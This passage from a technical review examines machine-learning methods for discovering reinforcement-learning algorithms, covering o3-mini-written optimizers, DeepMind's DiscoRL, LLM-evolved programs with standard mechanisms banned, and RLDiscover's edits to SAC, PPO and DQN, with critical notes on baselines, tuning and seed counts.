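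For positive advantages, the function from the miniature Atari games stops the update when r reaches about 1.19, almost where PPO does, and pushes back beyond that point. For negative advantages, it always returns zero, because the code multiplies a positive number by the advantage and then replaces any negative result with zero. As a result, nothing limits how far one update can reduce an action's probability. The function meets all three conditions on D, so the theory still covers it, but the code's comments do not mention the missing limit.

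For the No Features optimizer, the best function from Ant is

update = learning rate × s × ( g + 0.7·m₀.₅ + 0.3·m₀.₉₉₉ )

where g is the gradient, m₀.₅ and m₀.₉₉₉ are a fast and a slow running average, and s is 1.05 if the gradient and the blended average have the same sign and 0.95 if they don't. This is gradient descent with momentum, a decades-old method, plus a small adjustment. It uses three of the eight inputs. The neural network did not learn at all on Ant, and distillation could not repair it.

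The comparison favors o3-mini because its optimizers received a learning rate that the researchers had tuned separately for every task, including the test tasks. The tuned rates for gradient descent ranged from 0.00025 for pole balancing to 1.17 for Space Invaders. An optimizer given the right rate for each task has a large advantage over one that must set its own step sizes, but finding that rate takes some trial runs on every new task. The tests on other tasks were therefore not fully held out for o3-mini's optimizers.

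### Why it failed with OPEN

Goldie and colleagues found that o3-mini could not use OPEN's extra inputs properly, even though the prompt explained each one, and that many of its programs crashed. Its best published feed-forward function from Ant includes all of these inputs, so the model did not simply ignore them. The function multiplies the update by one minus the layer's depth, which the prompt defines as 1 in the final layer, so that layer never learns. It also divides by dormancy, as the prompt's own example did, so the weights leading into a neuron with a dormancy of 0.01 change 100 times as fast as they otherwise would.

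The function from the miniature Atari games takes the square root of the gradient's size early in training. A gradient of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, but the learning rate is still set for raw gradients. o3-mini gave a plausible reason for each of these ideas in its comments. But it could not work out the right scale for each input, and a few dozen scores are too few to determine so many scales at once.

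The recurrent version did better because the search started from Adam, a much stronger optimizer than plain gradient descent. The winning function is close to Adam and appeared early in the search. Later attempts to use more of the inputs did much worse.

Symbolic distillation also failed on OPEN. The formula it produced from the Ant network moves every parameter by the same 0.0004 at each step, plus noise. The formula does not include the gradient, so an agent trained with it cannot learn.

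Goldie and colleagues could not run o3-mini on LPG at all, because the prompt needs a working seed program and the literature has no standard algorithm that uses a vector with no fixed meaning. They conclude that a language model is a good choice when the inputs are few or easy to understand, a strong seed program exists, and there is time to tune settings on each new task. These results come from one pipeline and a model released in January 2025. Stronger models may well handle 20 inputs better, but they would still lack a seed program for LPG.

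### Cost, speed and readability

Black-box learning needs by far the most experience, since every step of evolution trains a whole population of agents. Distilling a learned network into a same-size copy needs no further experience and sometimes helps on new tasks, so Goldie and colleagues recommend trying it for most learned networks. A language model needs only tens of candidates, whereas the evolutionary search behind the Lion optimizer evaluated about 30,000 functions in a single run. Code from o3-mini also runs faster than a neural network once training starts.

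Distilled formulas are easier to read than a network's weights, but they often contain many unexplained constants, and the search time grows exponentially with formula length. Goldie and colleagues rate the language model's code as the most readable, partly because the model explains each proposal in words. The explanation can be wrong, as GPT-4's sometimes were, but anyone can check the code against it. This check reveals the missing limit in the miniature Atari function. Black-box learning remains the best choice for rules with many inputs and long memories.

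### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL applied black-box learning at a much larger scale. Like LPG, it learns both how to update the policy and what the agent should predict, and it uses no language model. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) summarize the work in *DiscoRL*, a companion page to their *Nature* paper.

Each agent outputs a policy and some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A neural network called the meta-network takes the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets. The loss measures how far the agent's outputs are from those targets, and gradient descent on this loss updates the agent. The outer loop then estimates how well the agents perform and uses a meta-gradient to adjust the meta-network. Many agents, each in its own environment, share one meta-network. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets teach the agents nothing useful at first.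 The released version is a recurrent network with 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's conversion of it for another programming library.

Oh and colleagues trained a first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it without further changes on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then trained a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections, and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and that it improved as they added training environments. The results on the three further games are better evidence of generality than the Atari scores, because the Atari games helped to shape the rules and the further games have very different observations and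 actions.

Independent tests give a more mixed picture. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN on six tasks, using five agents per method and four million steps each. Disco103 had the higher mean on two:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
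| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

The lead on Seaquest is well within the spread between agents. The test conditions were also far from those of the original work. Gaspard's agents read the game's memory through a small network, while Oh and colleagues' agents learned from images with large networks over 200 million steps. The test is therefore better evidence of how Disco103 behaves in small experiments than of its Atari results. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Luo and Li applied the rule to cooperative tasks. In a navigation task, the rule trailed a multi-agent version of PPO in short training runs but slightly overtook it when training lasted eight times as long.

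Searching for a learning rule from scratch takes a lot of compute. Gaspard reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores, and that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of experience. Gaspard also ran a small version of the procedure, with 225 million steps on 16 randomly generated games. The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the study but performed worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. A search that starts from DQN's code begins with DQN's performance.

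### What the invented predictions contain

Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's extra predictions anticipate important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and the policy's future entropy, meaning how evenly the agent will spread its probabilities over the available actions. Value estimates already track something close to large rewards. Predicting future entropy is more unusual, since standard algorithms such as DQN and PPO do not do it.

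An ablation in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) suggests that the predictions matter, at least on harder tasks. It compares the full rule with a "no-auxiliary" version, presumably one without these predictions, on the simple game Catch. The two versions ended with the same score on an 8 × 8 grid, but on a 16 × 16 grid the reduced version ended 0.76 lower on a normalized scale. The predictions could also hurt performance. On the small grid, the reduced version did better over the period after the researchers moved the rewards. Luo and Li found that in their cooperative tasks the predictions drifted close to maximum entropy, where they carry little information, though they still helped keep the policy from collapsing.

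### What code and networks can each express

In practice, a language model writes short functions from steps that already have names, such as clipping, momentum and sigmoid weights. Code can in principle express anything a network can, and a Python function could contain all 754,778 of Disco103's weights, but no language model would find those values by reading scores. By contrast, training a network can adjust the influence of 20 weak signals together, without anyone knowing what each contributes.

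Code can also state exact conditions, such as a different rule for negative advantages, and a person can prove that it meets the requirements for a drift function. Lu and colleagues repaired the β mistake in GPT-4's losses by editing the formula, whereas fixing a similar flaw in a meta-network would usually take more training. A language model can also change the program's structure wherever the interface allows it, while researchers fix a network's architecture before training. The formula drawn from LPO shows one way to combine networks and code: a network found the behavior, and people turned it into code. Goldie and colleagues suggest then using a distilled formula as the seed program for a language model.

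DiscoRL's rule improves as the outer loop adds environments, while o3-mini's weights don't change during a search. One possible remedy is *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates billions of algorithm-discovery tasks that developers could use to train language models to propose better algorithms.

o3-mini's functions are variants and recombinations by the grades of novelty used here. DiscoRL's predictions come closer to something new because the researchers left part of the agent's output undefined and let training give it a meaning. LPG has the same kind of undefined output, which left o3-mini with no program to start from. A language model might still invent a new quantity to predict if it could change what the agent outputs as well as how it learns, and later searches over whole reinforcement-learning programs give it more of that freedom.

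## Reinforcement learning with the standard mechanisms forbidden

o3-mini mostly adjusted the algorithms in its prompts. One way to find out whether a language model can go further is to forbid the known mechanisms. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, did this for reinforcement learning. Other searches, such as RLDiscover, edit the parts of SAC, PPO and DQN, but this one evolved complete training procedures and ruled out the central mechanisms of all three. Its two best programs learned a range of simulated control tasks, though they fell far behind SAC on two of the harder ones. Nearly all of their parts have close ancestors in published work.

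### What the bans rule out

Sygkounas and colleagues excluded three mechanisms in particular:

- An actor-critic structure has two learned parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value estimate that judges the actor's choices. PPO and SAC both work this way.
- A bootstrapped value target trains one prediction toward a number that contains another prediction. The target in DQN's loss, r + γ · max Q′, is an example, because the agent has observed only r.
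- A temporal-difference error is the gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped target.

Suppose a network predicts a return of 8, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the network predicts a return of 10 from the next situation. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bootstrapped target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the temporal-difference error is 2. Repeatedly correcting predictions to reduce such errors carries information about a distant reward back to the actions that led to it. A program that can't use these corrections needs another way to connect an action with its later consequences.

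The prompts also banned policy gradients, which make an action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. The first prompt, which asked for entirely new algorithms, banned evolutionary optimization, cross-entropy methods and imitation learning as well. The later prompts, which asked for changes to existing candidates, did not ban those three. The bans were instructions to the proposer, and the search score measured only performance, so breaking a ban did not lower a program's score.

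### How the search worked

Each candidate was a Python class containing a loss function and any extra networks it needed. The interface fixed the policy network (two layers of 256 units and an output layer), its optimizer, the way the agent explores and the amount of experience. Candidates could still vary much more than the drift functions and optimizers that o3-mini wrote, because they could, for example, learn their own model of the environment.

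The outer loop came from *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), which used it to evolve reward functions for driving and robot tasks, with people judging the resulting behavior. The programs are kept in separate groups called islands. A new program replaces the weakest member of its island if it scores at least as high as the island's average. Hazra and colleagues use the average rather than the best score as the threshold to keep the population varied.

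About 65% of new candidates came from macro mutation, in which the proposer rewrites one major component of a program. The proposer's prompt includes the program's scores, training measurements and error messages. Sygkounas and colleagues avoided smaller edits because early programs tend to have structural faults that changing a line can't fix.

The other 35% came from crossover, in which the proposer combines two programs. The software picks the first parent mainly by fitness, the name for the search score in evolutionary methods. It then gives every possible second parent the score

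S = α · F + (1 − α) · d

where F is that program's fitness, d is how much its code differs from the first parent's, and α is 0.5. The difference d is a normalized Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one program has a fitness of 0.60 but is nearly a copy of the first parent, with d = 0.05. Its score is 0.325. A program with a fitness of 0.45 and d = 0.70 scores 0.575. The chance of selection is proportional to exp(τS), so if τ were 5, the weaker but more distinctive program would be about 3.5 times as likely to become the second parent. The measure compares text rather than behavior, so renaming variables also makes a program look more distinctive.

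An ablation gives some support for balancing fitness against difference in code. Searches with α at 0 and at 1 reached a fitness of about 0.50 and 0.56, both below the main runs. The paper describes α = 0 as ignoring differences in code, but in the formula α = 0 ignores fitness, so it isn't clear which extreme did better.

### What the score measured

Every candidate trained from scratch on five tasks with five random seeds each, for a total of 25 runs. The tasks were CartPole (balancing a pole), MountainCar (rocking a weak car up a hill), Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm), LunarLander, and HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot). For each run, the software recorded the policy's highest return in any regular evaluation. It averaged these maxima over the seeds and rescaled them so that 0 and 1 stood for fixed reference returns. On MountainCar, the reference for success is −110 and the worst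 possible return is −200, so a return of −155 would count as 0.5 if those were the two bounds. Fitness is the mean of the rescaled scores over the five tasks.

Each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a ten-generation run took about 1,200 GPU-hours. Sygkounas and colleagues did two runs with GPT-5.2 as the proposer and two with Claude 4.5 Opus. The best programs had a final fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 in the GPT-5.2 runs and 0.37 to 0.47 in the Claude runs. For further analysis, the researchers kept only the best program from each GPT-5.2 run.

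They then tuned the constants inside each winner, such as the weights of its loss terms. A language model read the code and proposed a range for each constant, and software tested random settings from those ranges in each environment.

### CG-FPD: copying a planner

Sygkounas and colleagues expand the name CG-FPD in two ways, as Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation and as Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation. The second is closer to what the program does, though nothing in their description seems fractal. It trains a policy to copy the output of a planner:

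1. The policy network turns each observation into an internal vector z that summarizes the situation.
2. A dynamics model learns to predict the next z from the current z and an action. Two other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will end.
3. For a given situation, the planner draws many short sequences of actions close to what the policy would do, and follows each one through the dynamics model.
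4. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards, plus a bonus for keeping the episode going, minus a penalty for inconsistent internal vectors.
5. It draws new sequences close to the best ones and scores them again. This is the cross-entropy method, which is a way of searching by sampling and not the loss of the same name.
6. It averages the first actions of the final sequences, giving more weight to higher scores, and the policy trains to output that average.

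Suppose three plans for a single motor score 2, 1 and 0, and their first actions are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5. If the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the target action is the weighted average, about 0.54. Training moves a policy that outputs 0.3 toward that target. In tasks with a short list of actions, the target is a probability for each action. After training, the policy acts without the planner.

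Most of these steps have clear precedents. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built PlaNet, an agent that plans with the cross-entropy method inside a learned vector space, in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). It has no policy network or value estimate, so it must plan again at every step. Henaff, Whitney and LeCun had already trained a policy network to copy plans from a learned model in *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (2017), though they found the plans by gradient descent. AlphaZero, which plays board games, also trains its policy to imitate a planner, as *Pure Planning to Pure Policies and In Between* (2024) explains.

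The methods most similar to CG-FPD came later. POPLIN (2019) combined cross-entropy planning with copying. In *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (2023), Li, Jia and colleagues kept only the first step of each plan, as CG-FPD does, and proved that the policy never gets worse if the model of the environment is accurate. Unlike CG-FPD, their method adds a value estimate at the end of each plan.

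CG-FPD therefore uses the cross-entropy method and a form of imitation learning, to which Henaff and colleagues relate their copying step. The first prompt had excluded both mechanisms, but the later prompts did not, so a mutation or crossover may have introduced them.

### DF-CWP-CP: learning through the model

The other winner, DF-CWP-CP (Dual-Flow Confidence World Planning with Controllability Prior), also learns a model of the environment, but it has no separate planner to copy. Its networks predict the change in the observation, the reward and the end of the episode. Each prediction comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the product of the three is c. The policy then acts for a few imagined steps, and each step earns

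o = c · (r̂ − λ_d · d̂) − λ_r · (1 − c)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ is the predicted chance that the episode ends, and λ_d and λ_r are constants. Take r̂ = 1, d̂ = 0.1, λ_d = 1 and λ_r = 0.5. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, c is 0.65 and the step earns 0.41. If all three are 0.5, c is 0.125 and the same predicted reward earns −0.33. This discourages the policy from seeking out situations where the model is unreliable and happens to predict high rewards.

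The program squashes each step's result into the range from −1 to 1 and averages the steps. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the policy directly to raise this average. A second term raises the sensitivity of each step's result to the action, which favors situations where the agent's choices matter. This term is meant for tasks such as MountainCar, where the reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the goal. The program also keeps two slowly changing copies of the policy and penalizes the current policy for drifting from them.

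The main mechanism dates back at least to *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2015). One algorithm in that paper sends reward information backward through a learned model to the policy, without a value estimate. Heess and colleagues used real sequences of experience rather than imagined ones to limit the effect of errors in the model. They call the result of this kind of calculation an "analytic policy gradient". Sygkounas and colleagues state that DF-CWP-CP uses no policy-gradient objective, but this is true only if the term is limited to methods, such as PPO, that adjust the probabilities of actions already taken.

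The confidence penalty resembles *MOPO* (2020), which learns from a fixed dataset and subtracts a penalty for model uncertainty from the predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as r − λu, where u is the uncertainty. Here, u corresponds to 1 − c. The sensitivity term is related to empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as an agent's control over its environment together with its ability to sense that control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows mathematically that such measures depend on how sensitive the environment is to the agent's actions. DF-CWP-CP instead measures the sensitivity of its own score, which may be less common.

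### Results on ten environments

Sygkounas and colleagues compared both programs with four standard algorithms on the five search tasks and five new ones. A2C is a simpler actor-critic method than PPO. The table gives the mean return over five seeds, and higher is better.

| Environment | In the search? | PPO | A2C | DQN | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500 | 500 | 500 | – | 500 | 500 |
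| LunarLander | Yes | 247 | 247 | 250 | – | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −134 | −148 | – | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −64 | −214 | −62 | – | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 796 | – | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | No | −3.2 | −6.5 | – | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 49 | – | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
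| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 802 | – | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −32.4 | – | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

On each of LunarLander, MountainCar and Swimmer, at least one evolved program had the best mean score, though the lead on LunarLander was smaller than the spread between seeds. Every algorithm reached the maximum on CartPole and Inverted Pendulum, and a standard algorithm did best on the other five tasks. SAC scored about twice as high as CG-FPD on HalfCheetah and nearly three times as high on Walker2d. The PPO and SAC entries for Pusher have the same mean and standard deviation to two decimal places, so one may be a copying error.

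On Swimmer, a simulated three-link snake where CG-FPD's win looks clearest, a slightly higher discount γ would probably have put the standard algorithms ahead. Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) found in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* that standard algorithms do badly on it because of this one setting. At the usual value of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so the agent learns to fling its tail forward at the start and then gets stuck. With γ at 0.9999, SAC and three other standard algorithms scored above 300, compared with 248 for CG-FPD.

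The HalfCheetah baseline also looks weak. Li and colleagues, the RLDiscover team, trained a well-known open-source version of SAC on the same task for the same number of steps, a million, and it scored about 11,002. CG-FPD's 2,408 is less than a quarter of that. On a newer release of Walker2d, the open-source SAC scored 4,672, close to the 4,595 in the table.

### Best checkpoints and tuned constants

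Each return in the table comes from the best policy saved during a run, not the last one. The software evaluated policies every 5,000 steps, or 200 times in a million-step run, and kept the one with the highest score. It then tested that policy again over 100 episodes, which removes much of the luck in picking a maximum. The learning curves show that both programs often reached a good policy and then lost it. A run that reaches 250 and falls back to 50 gets the same score as one that stays at 250, so the search did not favor stable programs. The baselines were scored the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but the scores are weak evidence of how dependable any of the algorithms is.

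The tuning favors the evolved programs more directly. The table reports each program's best result after tuning on each environment, including the five not used in the search, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe no similar tuning for the baselines. Those five environments are therefore a held-out test of the programs' structure but not of their constants. Much the same is true of the tests of o3-mini's optimizers, whose learning rates were tuned.

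Sygkounas and colleagues also tested whether the bans limit CG-FPD's performance. They added an estimate of long-term return, trained with temporal-difference errors, to the end of each plan. The return fell from −106 to −122 on MountainCar, from 241 to 195 on LunarLander and from −2.67 to −3.27 on Reacher, while the spread between seeds shrank. They conclude that the lack of a value estimate does not limit CG-FPD. That holds at most for these three tasks, since the test left out HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where SAC's lead is largest. The test also kept the program's other settings from the version without a value estimate.

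### Does forbidding known mechanisms produce new ones?

The bans pushed GPT-5.2 away from the best-known algorithms, but in both runs it arrived at another established family, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The list of bans was fixed in advance, so it could not be extended to forbid that family. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) describes a stricter procedure called denial prompting, in which a model solves a programming problem, a detector names the techniques it used, and the next prompt forbids one of them. Under this procedure, a second search would have had to avoid planning with a learned model. A search for decomposition methods could forbid dictionary learning in the same way. However, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reports that denial prompting mostly raises originality while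 lowering quality. It helped with stories and poems but hurt on a set of practical problems.

Another approach is to start from a very plain seed program. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) began with a tree search that lacked the usual refinements, and argues that the mechanisms that appeared later were not simply memorized. The seed did not supply them, but the proposer may still have learned them from its training data. Banning the standard mechanisms at least removes the answers the proposer is most likely to have memorized.

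By the grades used here, both winners are recombinations. Sygkounas and colleagues also describe the programs as new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new forms of update, and they attribute this to the structure of the search space and the limits of the language model. Their data can't separate these explanations. They varied the language model that proposed programs, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude suggests that this choice affects the score. But the higher-scoring programs were still recombinations, and nobody graded the novelty of Claude's. All four runs used the same search space, and none was done without the bans for comparison.

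The interface doesn't seem to rule out a new kind of update, since a program could add a network whose outputs have no assigned meaning, as DiscoRL does. Selection may be more restrictive, because each candidate had to match its island's average before anyone tuned its constants. Sygkounas and colleagues warn that untuned constants can make a good update rule look much worse than it is. This would probably affect unfamiliar rules most, because the proposer has no published settings to copy for them.

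## Evolving the parts of SAC, PPO and DQN

Sygkounas and colleagues banned the standard mechanisms, and their programs fell well behind SAC on the harder tasks. Li and colleagues' RLDiscover instead starts from working code and has a language model rewrite parts of it. The average return rose on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, but much of the gain seems to have come from weak starting code. When nine of the SAC searches started from good open-source code instead, the median gain was 2.6%.

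### Five editable parts

Li and colleagues split each algorithm into five Python functions:

- The encoder transforms the raw observations before the networks receive them.
- The value target is the number that the critic learns to predict.
- The critic loss measures the gap between the critic's prediction and that target.
- The policy loss turns the critic's judgments into changes to the policy.
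- The exploration bonus adjusts the reward, usually to favor unfamiliar situations.

Network sizes and learning rates stay fixed. Each function receives the current training step and the total number of steps, and it can store values between calls. A candidate can therefore change its behavior during training, unlike GPT-4's preference losses.

SAC trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and its standard value target is

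y = r + γ · [ min( Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′) ) − α · log π(a′|s′) ]

Here a′ is an action the policy picks in the next situation, and α sets the size of the bonus for varied actions. The standard critic loss is the squared error (Q − y)². *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) explains why SAC takes the smaller prediction. The policy is trained to pick actions with high predicted returns, so it tends to pick ones the critic overrates, and these errors then spread through the targets. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it can also make the agent too cautious to explore.

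DQN had fewer parts where a change could make a difference: the encoder, the critic loss and the exploration bonus. Its policy is always to take the action with the highest predicted value, and the training software passed so few inputs to the value-target function that the result was always the usual DQN target.

### One part at a time, then all together

In the first phase, each batch of ten candidates changes a single function. A bandit rule chooses which one. The name comes from the problem of deciding which of several slot machines to play when their payouts are unknown. The rule picks the function k with the highest value of

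r̄ₖ + cₜ · √( ln t / nₖ ), where cₜ = √2 / √(1 + t/5)

The first term, r̄ₖ, is the average relative gain from earlier batches that changed function k. The second term is larger for functions that have had fewer batches, where nₖ is the number of batches for function k and t is the total for all functions. Suppose after ten batches the critic loss has had four, with an average gain of 15%, and the encoder has had two, with an average gain of 2%. The critic loss scores 0.15 + 0.62 = 0.77 and the encoder scores 0.02 + 0.88 = 0.90, so the next batch changes the encoder. A run has a budget of 240 candidates, or at most 24 batches, so the second term never becomes small. Unless the gains are large, the rule mostly cycles through the functions.

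The search stops changing a function after several batches in a row gain less than 2%. It then adds the best version of each function to the program, one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the score does not fall. In the second phase, a candidate may change any combination of functions, and each round starts from the best program so far. The next prompt includes short notes on what distinguished earlier winners.

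Li and colleagues tested both ideas with ablations. On the robot tasks, the search score is the return divided by a fixed reference, such as 15,000 for HalfCheetah. Over four SAC tasks, the full method averaged 0.784, compared with 0.758 without the first phase and 0.762 when every edit rewrote the whole program. Repeated searches with the same method often differed by more than these gaps, so the benefit of working part by part is uncertain.

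### Staged evaluation

Fully training a SAC candidate on three random seeds takes about 5.8 GPU-hours. RLDiscover therefore tests candidates in three stages. These are average figures for one search on SAC's locomotion tasks:

| Stage | Training steps | Random seeds | Candidates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 29 |

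The best candidate in each round moves up to the second stage. Others move up if they beat the first-stage score of the current second-stage leader. The whole search takes about 87 GPU-hours, while training all 230 candidates in full would take about 1,330, or 15 times as much.

A researcher with 87 GPU-hours would probably never train 230 candidates in full, so it is more useful to compare the staged search with one that uses the same compute to evaluate fewer candidates in full. For SAC, that compute is enough for 13 full evaluations, and the full-evaluation search averaged 0.700 against 0.784 for the staged one. For PPO, full evaluation did better on both tasks tested. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of staging, because the full-evaluation searches also rewrote whole programs and skipped the first phase. Li and colleagues claim an advantage for staging only on SAC, the algorithm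 for which they set the staging thresholds.

Short tests can also discard programs that learn slowly at first but do well later. Second-stage scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the results of full training. First-stage scores had a correlation of 0.73, but much of that comes from differences in scale between tasks.

### Weak and strong starting code

The searches started from the researchers' own implementations, and the median gain was 39.8% over 17 SAC tasks, 83.6% over five PPO tasks and 32.1% over four DQN tasks. Each search used a single task, and the reported return comes from that same task, so these medians are not held-out results. Li and colleagues retrained the winners before reporting them, which makes the reported returns depend less on lucky runs.

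On HalfCheetah, the gain from the search depended heavily on the starting code. The researchers' own SAC scored 5,094, and the search raised this to 9,054, a gain of 78%. The unmodified SAC from CleanRL, a public collection of reinforcement-learning code, scored 11,002 with the same network size and settings, so the search closed only about two thirds of the gap between the two implementations. When the search started from CleanRL, it reached 11,065, a gain of 0.6%. The SAC baseline of Sygkounas and colleagues was similarly weak on this task, so weak implementations may be common in this kind of study.

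Li and colleagues ran nine SAC tasks from both starting points. In the table, "evolved" means the best program from the search that started with the code in the previous column. The last column is the gain over the open-source code divided by the combined spread between seeds, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after the search.

| Task | Own SAC | Evolved | Open-source SAC | Evolved | Gain ÷ spread |
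|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 | 0.99 |
| walker-walk | 680 | 971 | 968 | 973 | 1.38 |
| walker-run | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 | 2.22 |
| quadruped-walk | 932 | 940 | 925 | 941 | 0.71 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 | 0.24 |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 | 0.58 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 | 0.04 |
| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5,166 | 5,644 | 0.94 |
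| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 | 1.34 |

On these nine tasks, the median gain was 20.1% over the researchers' own code and 2.6% over the open-source code. Six of the nine gains over the open-source code are smaller than one combined spread, but all nine are positive, which would have a 1 in 512 chance if each were a coin flip. That suggests a small real improvement, although choosing winners on the same tasks also inflates the results.

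But the search can do more than repair weak code. On Walker2d, the program evolved from the researchers' own SAC beat both the open-source code and the program evolved from that code.

Some of the PPO gains probably also came from repairing the starting algorithm. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on earlier versions of the same five robot tasks and found that normalizing the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Li and colleagues' PPO started with raw observations, and all five winners added some form of clipping or compression. Repair is a weaker explanation for the improvement on Hopper, where PPO's return rose from 1,920 to 3,526 and all three seeds scored above 3,400.

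### The 363-fold gain

The largest gain is on a task in which a simulated robot arm pushes an object. The average return rose 363-fold, from 5.0 to 1,825. The three evolved runs scored 240, 4,459 and 776, against a reference of 4,500 for a full score. All three beat the baseline, so the improvement looks real, but the ratio is so large mostly because the baseline was close to zero. If the baseline had scored 50, which is still a failure, the gain would have been about 37-fold.

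On a second arm task, picking up an object and placing it, the 141-fold gain in mean score comes from a single run. The evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on its three seeds, while the baseline scored 6.8, 9.8 and 3.9. The median score fell from 6.8 to 3.9.

Three seeds are often too few, and even ten can leave doubt. On MountainCar, one DQN winner averaged −178.6 over an early set of three runs and −144.9 over ten. In human research, *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) used about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks to compare six versions of SAC's critic. The main improvement came from multi-step targets computed from stored experience.

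The five winning arm programs also changed more than the learning rule. They all rewrote the observations, for example by adding distances between the hand and the object, and added a reward for progress toward the goal. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, by Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, evolved only observations and rewards. Evolving both together worked on grid worlds, locomotion and manipulation, while evolving either one alone failed in at least one domain. Much of the gain on the arm tasks may also come from the new observations and rewards. Like Eureka's rewards, these changes are specific to one kind of task.

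### Why the winners look alike

The winning programs from different searches share several mechanisms. Among the best SAC programs for the 17 tasks, 16 replaced the squared error with a robust loss, one that limits the influence of large errors. The winner for walker-walk uses a version of the Huber loss. With e = Q − y, it is

ℓ(e) = e² / (2δ) if |e| < δ, and |e| − δ/2 otherwise

If δ is 2, an error of 1 costs 0.25 and an error of 10 costs 9, or 36 times as much. With a squared error, it would cost 100 times as much. The program also adjusts δ at every step:

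δ ← 0.99 · δ + 0.01 · (90th percentile of |e| in the batch)

This is an average that the program updates during training. It keeps roughly the largest tenth of errors in the linear part of the loss, whatever the scale of the rewards. The program gives overestimates a weight between 0.55 and 0.75, and underestimates one minus that weight. The weight on overestimates rises when the two critics disagree more than usual. Nine of the 17 winners adjust their loss in a similar way.

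Twelve of the SAC winners also change their target during training, shifting weight between the minimum of the two critics and their mean or maximum. Programs for walking and running usually start with the more optimistic estimate and move toward the minimum, while programs for robot arms and driving mostly do the reverse. By the end of training, the programs for quadruped-walk, Humanoid and Walker2d compute exactly the standard SAC target.

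Li and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence that the mechanisms are useful. But the same language model produced all the algorithms from similar prompts and starting code, so the searches could agree because the model kept proposing what it already knew. Robust losses were already common in reinforcement learning, and DQN normally uses the Huber loss. If most of the rejected candidates also had a robust loss, 16 out of 17 is little evidence that a robust loss helps. A direct test would be to put the squared error back into each winner and retrain it.

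Earlier experiments by people give reasons for doubt. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO did worse with the Huber loss than with the squared error on all five robot tasks, at every threshold they tried. Yet all five of RLDiscover's PPO winners use a robust loss. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) trained DQN on the same four small tasks as RLDiscover, and the squared error did much better than the Huber loss. Li and colleagues count three of their four DQN winners as having robust losses, but one of these uses expectile regression, a lopsided squared error that does not limit the effect of large errors.

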